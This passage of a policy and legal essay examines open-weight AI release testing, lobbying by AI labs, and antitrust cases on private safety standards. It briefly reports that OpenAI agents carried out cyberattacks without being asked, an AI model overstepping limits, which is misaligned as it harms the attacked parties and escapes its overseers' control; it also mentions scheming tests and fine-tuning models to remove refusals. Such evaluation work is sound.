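The company first ran its own tests for dangerous knowledge, general misuse and harmful prompts in text, images and audio. It then gave four outside organisations early access to the model. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules, FAR.AI checked whether the model would help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage. Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide, which is relevant to a kind of claim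 that most safety frameworks ignore.

In the third part of the assessment, adversarial fine-tuning, Thinking Machines retrained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and then tested what they could do. These versions are closer than the originals to what a criminal would have. They gave no help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what other open-weight models give, so the company concluded that publishing the models was unlikely to add material risk. It credits the framework for this kind of test to OpenAI, which studied the worst-case risks of open-weight models in 2025.

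The forty-person lab could carry out such a test, unlike monitoring, because the test takes place before the lab publishes the weights. The test might be expensive, though, and a lab that had to hire four outside organisations for each model would face the fixed costs that burden small hosted developers. The plant's owner would also need to show that the test would have revealed the danger and led a reasonable lab to withhold the weights.

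Developers could also filter the training data, leaving out dangerous material so that users have less to uncover when they remove refusals. Early results are promising for biological and chemical weapons, where filtering has reduced models' performance on dangerous tasks without affecting unrelated abilities. Thinking Machines suggests that this works because much of the necessary knowledge, such as laboratory procedures, comes from particular documents. A capable model might still work out what is missing, and dangerous knowledge may be too hard to separate from ordinary knowledge. This could be a serious problem when filtering out knowledge useful for cyberattacks, because the skills needed to write a worm overlap with those of ordinary programming.

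Staged release gives defenders time to prepare. Selected organisations might use a hosted version to find and repair weaknesses in their software before anyone can download the model. A later stage could let users retrain the model on the developer's servers, where the developer can still monitor them and withdraw access. Defenders may also have some time to prepare without a formal programme. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. That gap helps only if defenders can use the closed models and act on what they find.

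Transformer recommends stricter conditions for more capable models, perhaps with some weights available only to verified users. Özcan and colleagues favour a similar tiered system.

Finally, a custom could require comparison with models that are already available, but developers would have to choose the right ones. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with its closed models is of limited use because a criminal whom OpenAI would ban from GPT-5 gains a great deal from a slightly weaker model that nobody can take away. Comparing one open-weight model with another, as Thinking Machines did, gives a better estimate of the added risk.

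That comparison should focus on what the models can do. *抗衡中國開源AI影響力 美國擬推「安全港」促模型穩定釋出* (林, 2026) cites a US government evaluation in which models from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with up to 94 per cent of malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. This gap matters for hosted services and for users who leave a model unchanged, but much less if a criminal can retrain either model to comply.

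Comparing each new model with the latest open-weight model also lets risk accumulate. If each of ten successive releases raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by half a percentage point, each may seem insignificant, but together they add five points. Developers could avoid this by also comparing each model with the tools that existed at a fixed date, as OpenAI's framework does for biological weapons.

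These practices are not yet precise or common enough for an expert to present them as a settled custom. Thinking Machines describes its approach as incomplete and has not yet said what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next. The EU's Code of Practice encourages open developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users. The White House's voluntary review programme apparently excludes open-weight models, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* (August 2026), so it is unlikely to produce shared tests for them.

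There is some agreement on minimum requirements, though. AI Frontiers opposes most restrictions on open models but accepts that governments could require frontier developers to get outside evaluations, share the results with government institutes and document why they decided to release a model. Developers could do all of this before they release the weights and lose control of the model.

### Safe harbours

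A safe harbour could reduce uncertainty by protecting developers that meet stated conditions. Atkinson proposes a narrow one for scientific research. To qualify, a developer would have to be a nonprofit institution whose main purpose is research rather than product development. Its licences would have to forbid commercial use and require people who share modified versions to do so on the same terms. Only verified researchers affiliated with nonprofit institutions could have access.

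The forty-person lab would not qualify because it is a business, and neither would a university that let anyone download its model. The proposal therefore protects controlled sharing among researchers but not open-weight release as most developers practise it. If the protection covered negligence and a researcher leaked a model, a stranger injured by the model might be able to sue only a criminal who had disappeared.

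Leading labs want protection from antitrust claims so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft and imitation of their models. In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill to allow such cooperation, according to 林. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (October 2026) proposes requiring labs that claim this protection to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models have passed independent risk evaluations.

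This would protect the labs from antitrust claims, but not from injury claims. If a criminal used one of the published models to wreck a bottling plant, the plant's owner could still sue the developer for negligence, although the developer would cite the independent evaluation as evidence of care. Competitors and customers harmed by cooperation that antitrust law would otherwise prohibit might go uncompensated. Smaller open developers would get no protection unless they joined the scheme. They could build on the leading labs' weights, but might also lose users to those labs.

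A safe harbour from injury claims would help the forty-person lab much more. Suppose a statute barred negligence claims against any developer that had tested a retrained version of its model and passed an outside evaluation. In the earlier example, $1.8 million of expected damage a year would then fall on people such as the plant's owner, many of whom had never used the model. Publication would still produce $2.5 million of benefits, but at the victims' expense. The lab would also have little financial reason to filter its training data unless the statute required it. A legislature could make developers buy insurance or contribute to a compensation fund, but giving a model away would then cost more.

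The Manhattan Institute's bargain could affect developers that never agreed to it. If several leading labs regularly published weights after independent evaluations, an expert could call those evaluations the custom for open-weight release. The forty-person lab could at least follow that custom if it could afford the evaluators, but the leading labs would still have set it.

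## What leading developers have lobbied for

Lobbying is some of the best evidence of leading AI developers' aims. A company that hoped to burden a publisher of open weights, or the forty-person lab in the bottling-plant case, could ask for a statute instead of waiting for an expert witness to cite its safety framework. No court has yet decided whether one developer's framework sets the standard of care for another, but the leading developers have often told legislatures which rules they want.

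### What each motive predicts

A company that wanted to raise its rivals' costs would ask for binding rules, because rivals can ignore voluntary ones. It would want rules that resemble what it already does, apply to the rivals whose competition keeps its prices down, and cost those rivals more than they cost the company. Companies with other motives would make some of the same requests.

| Motive | What the company would ask for | What would count against this motive |
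|---|---|---|
| Raising rivals' costs | Binding rules close to its own practice | Exemptions for the rivals that matter |
| Concern about danger | Binding rules for anyone able to build a dangerous model, itself included | Weak rules, or strict ones that spare it |
| Avoiding liability | Legal protection for companies that comply | Leaving injury claims intact |
| Heading off stricter law | A mild federal law that overrides the states | Federal rules that states may exceed |

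A company can have several of these motives at once, and its lobbyists may not share those of its researchers.

### Two Californian bills

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write a safety protocol and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Open-weight developers were among the bill's most worried opponents, so opposing it would have been an odd choice for OpenAI and Google if they had mainly wanted to burden those developers. The two companies' opposition fits much better with a wish to avoid liability.

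In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic asked for amendments to California's SB 1047. It proposed that the state act mainly after a catastrophe, and that the quality of a company's safety protocol then help determine whether the company had taken reasonable care. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Newsom vetoed it.

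Anthropic's proposal came close to asking that safety frameworks become the legal standard of care. But under it, each company would have been judged by its own protocol, and Anthropic would have been exposed to liability if its protocol was poor. The forty-person lab would have been far below the cost threshold.

SB 53, which California passed in 2025, is closer to what the cost-raising hypothesis predicts, because it made the leading developers' existing practice a legal duty. Anthropic had proposed similar rules for the whole country, partly to stop developers from later withdrawing disclosures that were still voluntary, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. But the proposal exempted start-ups and small developers, and Anthropic cited SB 53's exemption for smaller companies as one reason for endorsing the bill. Most of the large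 rivals that the law did cover were already publishing frameworks, so Anthropic had little to gain from their extra costs.

OpenAI originally opposed SB 53 and later pushed to toughen it, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company that has already paid to comply with a law has less reason to resist it and more reason to want competitors to comply too. OpenAI may also have changed its mind about the danger from AI.

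### The federal proposals of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both published plans for a federal law. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives no such figures, but its main duties are aimed at large developers and the most capable models. OpenAI also warns against "locking today's industry structure into law".

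Both plans would exempt the forty-person lab, but Anthropic's would cover some well-funded newcomers with little revenue. For example, it would cover a new company that has $50 million in revenue, spends $1.2 billion a year on research and trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 would not, because the model is below the law's computing threshold. Covering such a company might reflect a wish to burden well-funded newcomers, or equally the fact that it can build a dangerous model before it has many customers.

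A draft bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress differs from both plans.

| | OpenAI, June | Anthropic, June | Anthropic's draft bill, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Yearly audit, and a federal evaluation before release | At least one qualified independent evaluator | Registered evaluators, whom the labs may pay |
| Government power to stop a release | None | Several options, from agency orders to lawsuits | Only through a court, and only for an imminent catastrophe |
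| State laws on frontier safety | Federal law overrides them | Federal law overrides them narrowly, and only if it is rigorous | Federal law overrides them |

A desire to escape lawsuits, one of the four motives, is a poor explanation for the liability proposals in the June plans, because the companies with the most money to lose in court did not ask for broad protection. Anthropic proposed that compliance should give a company no immunity, safe harbour or presumption in its favour, and that state injury claims should survive. OpenAI rejected "blanket safe harbors", which leaves room for narrower ones.

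But leaving negligence law alone also means that a federal statute could, like SB 53, help create a custom that binds the labs it exempts. A leading developer could therefore support a generous exemption and still have a chance to burden the exempt labs. Nothing in either plan suggests that this was its aim.

Three other requests fit the cost-raising hypothesis better than the safety duties do. OpenAI wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not passed a recognised evaluation, and it wants the evaluation to cover the deployed system, including its safeguards. A company that hosts one service could have it evaluated once, while an open-weight model might need a separate evaluation for each organisation that runs it, unless the agencies accepted a shared one.

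Anthropic wants developers to monitor for "distillation attacks" and report them to the government and to one another. In these attacks, a competitor trains its model on another model's answers without permission. Stopping the attacks would prevent dangerous abilities from spreading to developers with weaker safeguards. It would also make it more expensive to build a competing model.

Both companies also support tighter controls on exports of AI chips, which are meant to raise Chinese developers' costs. They justify the controls by citing the danger of authoritarian states taking the lead in AI. Although the controls have nothing to do with safety custom, they are the clearest case of either company asking for a rule that hurts competitors more than itself.

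### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

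*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to stop a model, and the court would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

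The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that it would probably make dangerous models harder to block than under existing law.

The draft looks far more like an attempt to head off stricter law than an attempt to burden rivals, since its audits would be cheap enough for smaller competitors to buy. Hashim attributes the draft to Anthropic's fear of a hostile and unpredictable administration. That fear would give even a company that takes AI's dangers seriously a reason to limit government power.

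An Anthropic spokesperson described the draft as representing the June framework, but the draft was weaker in at least two respects. The framework had suggested that an agency might act if a developer failed to complete a required evaluation, without proving that a catastrophe was imminent. It had also opposed overriding state laws unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the framework's own strongest measures.

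Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, answered that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted and that some newer ideas were not ready for legislation. He conceded that the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, accepts that a company need not open with its ideal bill, but objects that a draft like this gives legislators a low starting point.

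That autumn, Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing their own bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk (2026). This suggests that Anthropic has considerable influence in Congress, but its motive is unclear, since it may have wanted either stronger or weaker terms.

### Asking everyone to slow down

A month before the leak, Amodei (2026) had asked for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a group of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks without being asked to. Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

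This is the sequence in Denicolò's signalling model, where a firm adopts a precaution voluntarily and the government then imposes it on a rival. Amodei says openly that he wants other companies to copy Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice puts pressure on the rest. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then take more interest in those practices.

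That is a plan to set industry custom, but not necessarily to make the custom expensive to follow. The plan includes publishing safety techniques for others to use, which lowers rivals' costs.

A slowdown has a more obvious commercial attraction for the leading company, which stays ahead if every company improves its models at the same limited rate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, which matters even if his concern is genuine. But Karpf also notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, although their companies would have given up a chance to catch up. The AI Daily Brief reports that more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, signed a letter on the same theme.

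The leading companies might all gain from a slower race if each could spend less on keeping up with the others. A complaint about such a slowdown would allege collusion, which is why Amodei sought a narrow antitrust waiver and why chatbot subscribers have sued.

OpenAI's requests became stricter over the summer. In June it wanted developers to keep the final decision on every release. On 9 September, according to Stanciuc, it asked Congress for mandatory monitoring of misaligned models, prompt notice when a model gets around security controls, and alignment tests that a model must pass before deployment. It also backed four California bills, including ones on independent evaluation and standards for auditors. These requests followed a serious failure by OpenAI's own agents and addressed the same problem. Stanciuc is still suspicious, remarking that a company asking for regulation usually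 wants a particular kind.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called on the United States to lead work on shared international standards, with common measurements and a common way of reporting incidents. Of all these requests, this one could do the most to create a custom precise enough for the plant's expert to cite. A common test might also be cheaper for the forty-person lab than developing its own, particularly if the standard-setters published it for free.

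By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had diverged on enforcement. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Amodei now wanted an agency with the power to stop even a training run, while Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on AI capabilities with no government role. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused the training of its most capable models in September, a real sacrifice for a company in a close race. Anthropic had made a small one by beginning a 14-day waiting period before using new models to improve later ones.

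Amodei had also moved away from the leaked bill. As Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum that states could exceed. He repeated that companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with every regulation.

### The dispute over open weights

The most direct argument about rivals came in July 2026 in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a public letter urging policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open-weight models. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and many smaller companies signed it. They argued that depending on a few closed models weakens competition and creates single points of failure. They also defended distillation as a normal technique, while accepting targeted action against unlawful copying.

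Anthropic did not sign. It made a separate statement, in which it opposed a blanket ban on open weights.

The letter is some evidence against the theory that closed developers want to suppress open ones, because OpenAI and Google sell access to closed models and still signed it. But signing required little of them. It did not commit them to release any model openly, and OpenAI's proposed limits on federal use of unevaluated systems remained in its blueprint. Supporters of openness have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Microsoft rents out computers to run it on.

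During the same dispute, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, spoke about official warnings against Chinese models. David Sacks, an investor who has served as President Trump's AI adviser, responded with a charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Ball replied that he had been making a prediction, not a proposal.

The distinction matters for judging Ball's motive, since people often predict policies they dislike. It matters less to a Chinese developer, because a bank that expects an official warning may drop the developer's model before any official acts. Sacks's charge would be much stronger with evidence that a leading developer had asked officials for the warning.

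### Capture or concern

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that only rich companies could afford the independent testing Amodei wants, and that a power to block models would suppress open-source competitors. But the thresholds in Anthropic's own plan exempt companies that could not afford the tests. The argument about open source is more persuasive. Because nobody can withdraw open weights, a cautious agency would probably demand more evidence before allowing their release, and Anthropic would not have to provide that extra evidence for its hosted models.

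Critics also point to the timing. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) observes that the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. The timing proves little about Amodei, because he called for regulation in Senate testimony in July 2023, when Chinese models were not yet a serious threat to American ones.

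The companies' best defence is that they have asked for rules that would leave them with less money and power. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares AI to aircraft and proposes that government should be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model, including one of Anthropic's. Anthropic also gave $20 million to Public First, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) contrasts this with the $125 million that Leading the Future, a political committee that wants lighter regulation, planned to spend. Brockman, OpenAI's president, is one of that committee's donors, even though OpenAI is asking Congress for mandatory rules.

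Google's record is too limited to conclude much from. The company opposed SB 1047 and signed the open-weight letter, and neither act suggests a campaign to burden smaller developers.

Even sincere developers may write the rules poorly, because a developer will naturally regard the precautions it knows as the sensible ones and may never consider what they would cost a company organised differently. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, makes it a minimum condition of any federal law that developers do not set the safety standards alone.

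### Which acts would tell the motives apart

Support for binding rules is weak evidence because both motives predict it. Suppose an observer starts with even odds between concern about danger and a wish to burden small rivals, and thinks a company with either motive would support binding rules nine times out of ten. Seeing the company support them leaves the odds where they were. Now suppose that a concerned company would support an exemption for small developers eight times out of ten, and a company trying to burden them only four times out of ten. Support for the exemption then moves the odds to

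0.8 / 0.4 = 2 to 1

in favour of concern. The figures are invented, and the result depends on which rivals the company has in mind. A company worried about Meta or a Chinese lab would lose nothing by exempting a lab with forty employees.

A company's support for rules stricter than its own practice is better evidence of sincere concern about safety, because the company would have to change what it does to comply. Amodei's proposal to let an agency stop training runs is one example. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic still supported it after falling behind, when a slowdown would no longer protect a lead.

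Anthropic's June framework suggests funding evaluators with government money or a common industry fund. If the largest developers paid the most into such a fund and small labs could use the evaluators cheaply, this would narrow the cost gap that a strategy of raising rivals' costs depends on. The leaked draft, by contrast, allowed each lab to pay its own evaluator.

A more direct test of developers' motives would be whether they propose a clause stating that the practices a statute requires of large developers are not evidence of the care that smaller ones owe. The clause would prevent practices that became customary because of the statute from being held against a forty-person lab. Neither June plan contains such a clause. But a company that cared only about safety might also oppose it, because a small lab's model can wreck a bottling plant as badly as a large lab's can.

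## Antitrust cases on private safety standards

Leading AI developers can ask Congress for a law that hurts their competitors without violating antitrust law, even if that is their only aim. They have much less protection if they write a standard through a private body and customers and insurers then follow it. The Supreme Court drew this distinction most fully in a dispute about electrical conduit, and lower courts have since applied it in cases about fuel tanks and septic systems.

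### The Sherman Act and Noerr immunity

The main American antitrust statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, so a plaintiff must prove an agreement between at least two parties. Section 2 prohibits monopolising a market or attempting to, and it can apply to a company acting alone. Having a monopoly does not by itself violate section 2, as *Access to Pipelines* (1983) notes in discussing natural-gas companies. The company must also have won or kept the monopoly by improperly excluding competitors, rather than by selling a better product. A business that proves it lost money because of a violation of either section can recover three times its losses.

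Almost every commercial agreement restrains trade a little, so courts prohibit only unreasonable restraints. A few kinds, such as price-fixing between competitors, are illegal whatever justification the companies offer. Courts judge most others by the rule of reason, under which they weigh a restraint's harm to competition against its benefits.

Noerr immunity protects genuine attempts to obtain government action. It takes its name from *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961). Railroads competing with truckers for long-distance freight had run a deceptive publicity campaign to turn the public against the truckers and win laws restricting them. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the campaign did not violate the Sherman Act.

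*Indian Head, Inc. v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (1987), the decision by the Second Circuit federal appeals court in the conduit dispute, summarises why antitrust law generally permits self-interested lobbying. Elected representatives need to hear what people want, and people often know most about matters where they have money at stake. Banning such lobbying might also infringe the constitutional right to petition the government. The railroads' campaign directly damaged the truckers' relations with their customers, but the Supreme Court treated this damage as incidental to a political campaign.

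In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Court protected large mine owners and union officials who had persuaded the Secretary of Labor to raise minimum wage levels, which squeezed small coal producers. Joint efforts to influence officials are legal, it held, even if their purpose is to eliminate competition. (The industry-wide wage contract that Williamson analysed was a separate part of the same dispute.)

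In *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), the Supreme Court extended the immunity to proceedings before agencies and courts, but denied it to a group of trucking companies accused of opposing every licence application their competitors made, regardless of merit. The Court called this a "sham". A company engaged in a sham uses the process itself to hurt a competitor and does not really want the decision it is asking for.

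### The vote on plastic conduit

The leading case on private standards is the Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). It concerned the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association revises every three years. The association, a private body, then had more than 31,500 members, including manufacturers, insurers, firefighters, academics and officials.

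The code had no legal force of its own, but few sellers of electrical products could ignore it. Private laboratories normally refused to certify products that did not meet it. Many insurers would not cover buildings that did not comply with it, and many inspectors, contractors and distributors would not use products that did not comply. A 1982 survey found that 25 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the code word for word, and another 19 states had adopted it with amendments, changing 12 of its 114 articles on average.

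Conduit is the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls and floors, and in 1980 almost all of it was steel. That year Carlon, a division of Indian Head, began selling plastic conduit. Carlon claimed its product was more flexible, cheaper to install and less prone to short circuits. But there was a scientific basis for concern that plastic conduit might burn in a high-rise fire and give off toxic fumes.

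Carlon had proposed in 1978 that the code permit plastic. One of the association's expert panels first rejected the proposal, then approved it in December 1979 after more fact-finding and field demonstrations. Under the association's rules, no single interest could hold more than a third of a panel's seats. But the proposal also needed a simple majority at the annual meeting in Boston in May 1980, where any member could vote.

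Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to pack that meeting. They recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic conduit. Allied recruited 155 of them, including sales agents, employees of divisions that sold no electrical products, and the wife of a sales director. The steel companies spent over $100,000 on memberships, registration and travel.

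According to the Second Circuit, Allied provided a detailed seating chart and boxed lunches and told its voters to "stay nailed to their seats". Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to relay voting instructions. Few of the recruits had the technical documents they needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke against the proposal. Carlon had brought four employees. It had not realised until mid-April that members could move from the floor to send the proposal back to the panel. By then it was too late to enrol more voters, who had to join at least 30 days before the meeting.

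The motion to send the proposal back passed by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted for it, the other members opposed it by 390 to 164. Carlon appealed, but the association's board found that Allied had circumvented the rules without violating them.

Indian Head sued under section 1. The judge told the jury to apply the rule of reason, under which Indian Head had to prove that the harm to competition outweighed the benefits of standard-setting. The jury found that Allied had broken none of the association's rules and had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. It still found Allied liable, because Allied had subverted the association's consensus process, had harmed competition and could have opposed plastic in less restrictive ways. The jury awarded $3.8 million for lost profits, which trebling raised to $11.4 million, roughly a hundred times what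 the steel companies had spent on the vote.

The expert panel approved plastic conduit in 1979, but Carlon had to wait until the association's 1984 code for approval in buildings of less than three storeys, and until 1987 for approval in all buildings. This shows how valuable a delay can be to an established company. The later approvals don't show that Allied had invented the danger, since the evidence may have improved in the meantime.

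### Why Allied had no immunity

The trial judge set the verdict aside, holding that Noerr immunity protected Allied. The appeals court restored the verdict, and the Supreme Court agreed by seven votes to two.

Allied argued that the association resembled a legislature because so many governments routinely adopted its code. Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, answered that no government had given the association official authority and that some of its voters stood to gain from limiting competition. The Second Circuit had earlier raised a practical objection, asking how many governments would have to adopt a private code, and with how few changes, before the people who wrote it counted as legislators. It also pointed out that more than half of the states and cities in Allied's own survey had amended or rejected the code.

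Allied's better argument was that it had been trying to influence governments through the code. Brennan conceded that this had "some force" and that Allied's effort was genuine. But he refused to excuse everything companies do in the hope of influencing government, because competitors could then agree on a price and claim immunity on the grounds that they intended to propose it to a regulator. The Second Circuit had made a similar point with a case about AT&T, which set a tariff that allegedly hurt competitors and then filed it with the federal communications regulator. AT&T had decided on the tariff in its own boardroom, so filing it with the regulator did not turn it into a petition.

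Brennan also distinguished persuading others to make a decision from making it oneself. The railroads in *Noerr* had tried to persuade the public and the government, whereas Allied had controlled enough votes to decide the outcome. The association's members included companies that made, sold and bought conduit, so their decision to exclude plastic conduit was partly an implicit agreement not to trade in it.

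The holding is narrow. It applies to a company that has an economic interest in a standard and exercises decision-making authority over it in a private association of market participants. Such a company loses Noerr immunity only for the effect that the standard has "of its own force in the marketplace", such as when an insurer or contractor rejects a product that is still legal. Indian Head did not seek damages for sales that Carlon lost because governments wrote the code into law, although Allied said that these laws caused most of the harm to competition.

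Allied could still have lobbied every state legislature with full immunity, alone or with other steel companies. Brennan added that it remained free to argue its case with accurate scientific evidence before an impartial standards body. In a footnote, he described the dispute as "close to the line" between political and commercial activity.

The Supreme Court denied Allied immunity but declined to decide the separate question of whether its conduct violated the Sherman Act, which left the Second Circuit's ruling against Allied in place. Allied had argued in the Second Circuit that scientific evidence supported keeping plastic out of the code. The court answered that the objective merit of a restraint had never been a defence, just as companies that fix prices cannot defend themselves by showing that the price was reasonable.

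The comparison to price-fixing goes too far. Price-fixing is illegal whatever its benefits, but the jury in this case had to weigh benefits, and safety is one of the main benefits a product standard can have. The ruling is easier to defend on the court's other ground, that Allied had used uninformed voters to overturn an expert panel's decision.

### Justice White's objections

Justice White, who had written the Court's opinion in *Pennington*, dissented along with Justice O'Connor. He thought Allied had a stronger claim to immunity than the railroads, because a publicity campaign might not lead to a law, while almost every state would adopt the electrical code. If legislatures had written their own codes, Allied and its allies could have testified against plastic together without risking an antitrust suit. White saw no good reason to treat them differently just because governments had left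 the drafting to a private body.

White also feared that the decision would discourage the useful work of writing private codes and standards. More than 400 private organisations did this work, and they depended on manufacturers who understood the products. Any safety standard excludes some products. Even if Allied had brought no extra voters and simply convinced the members that plastic was dangerous, Carlon would have lost the same sales and could have brought the same suit. A jury would then have had to decide whether the product was safe.

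Brennan replied that the holding applied only to interested parties who exercised decision-making authority, not to those who only argued for a position. White answered that every such organisation had parties of the first kind, since manufacturers normally vote on standards as well as argue about them.

White was probably right that the holding reaches most standards bodies. He was less convincing about the consequences. He wrote that companies might face treble damages unless they could prove they had no evil motives, but Indian Head had to prove its case to the jury. A company that votes honestly on good evidence can lose its immunity and still win under the rule of reason. It would still have to pay for the trial, and that cost might keep some experts away from standards bodies.

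### A missing seal and a planted question

*Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961) was a Supreme Court case about a manufacturer of gas burners that could not get a trade association's seal of approval. The manufacturer alleged that the tests were not objective and that some of its competitors influenced them. It also alleged that two gas distributors in the association refused to supply gas for burners that lacked the seal.

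The trial court had dismissed the complaint without hearing evidence. The Supreme Court reversed because nobody would buy a burner, "whatever may be their virtues", if they could not buy gas for it. The ruling established only that the manufacturer's allegations, if true, described a violation of section 1. The case is most useful as an example of enforcement. Justice Brennan later cited it in *Allied Tube* for the rule that companies face closer scrutiny when they act together to enforce a private standard than when they merely agree on one.

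The Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) shows that a company may need to do little to use a respected standard against a competitor. The society published more than 400 codes and standards, and 46 states had adopted its code for boilers. The code required every heating boiler to have a device that shuts off the fuel when the water falls too low, since the boiler may otherwise overheat or explode.

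McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the 1960s Hydrolevel introduced a version with a short time delay, so that bubbling water would not shut the boiler down unnecessarily. Early in 1971 Hydrolevel won over Brooklyn Union Gas, an important McDonnell & Miller customer.

John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin. James and Hardin then helped draft a letter asking the society whether a device with a time delay complied, worded to get a negative answer. The society passed the letter to Hardin, who wrote the reply himself and avoided having to show it to the whole subcommittee by treating it as "unofficial". A full-time employee of the society signed the reply without checking whether it was correct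 and sent it on the society's stationery.

The reply said that a time delay gave no positive assurance that the water would stay above the danger point. This reasoning was bad engineering, because a manufacturer could place the device high enough on the boiler to allow for the delay. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff nevertheless told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed to meet the code. When Hydrolevel complained, the society confirmed the first part of the reply but added that the code did not prohibit time delays. Customers remained wary, and Hydrolevel eventually sold all its assets, except its lawsuit, for salvage value.

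James's part in drafting the question became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. In an internal recommendation from 1973, a McDonnell & Miller executive praised James's skill in getting code-writing bodies to "legislate" in favour of the company's products. He called this a planned strategy and credited it with helping the company win more than 70 per cent of the market. The executive was arguing that the company should keep James, so he may have exaggerated the results. But the document is unusually direct evidence that a company set out to use private safety codes against its competitors. Scheffman and Higgins would want to see such evidence alongside proof of actual harm, and Hydrolevel's collapse provides some of that proof.

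McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hardin's employer, an insurance company, for $75,000. The case against the society continued, and six of the nine justices held it liable for volunteers who had been serving another company's interests. Justice Blackmun, writing for five of them, reasoned that customers had trusted the reply because it carried the society's name, and that only the society could take systematic steps to prevent such abuse. If the society were liable only for misconduct it had approved, it would have a reason not to look for any.

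Justice Powell, dissenting, warned that the society received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone and might stop answering them. The trial court had ordered the society to pay more than $7 million, although the appeals court sent that figure back for recalculation. But the society's response supports Blackmun. After the dispute began, it started publishing its answers to written inquiries, and the extra scrutiny led it to correct a few of them.

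### The safeguards courts look for

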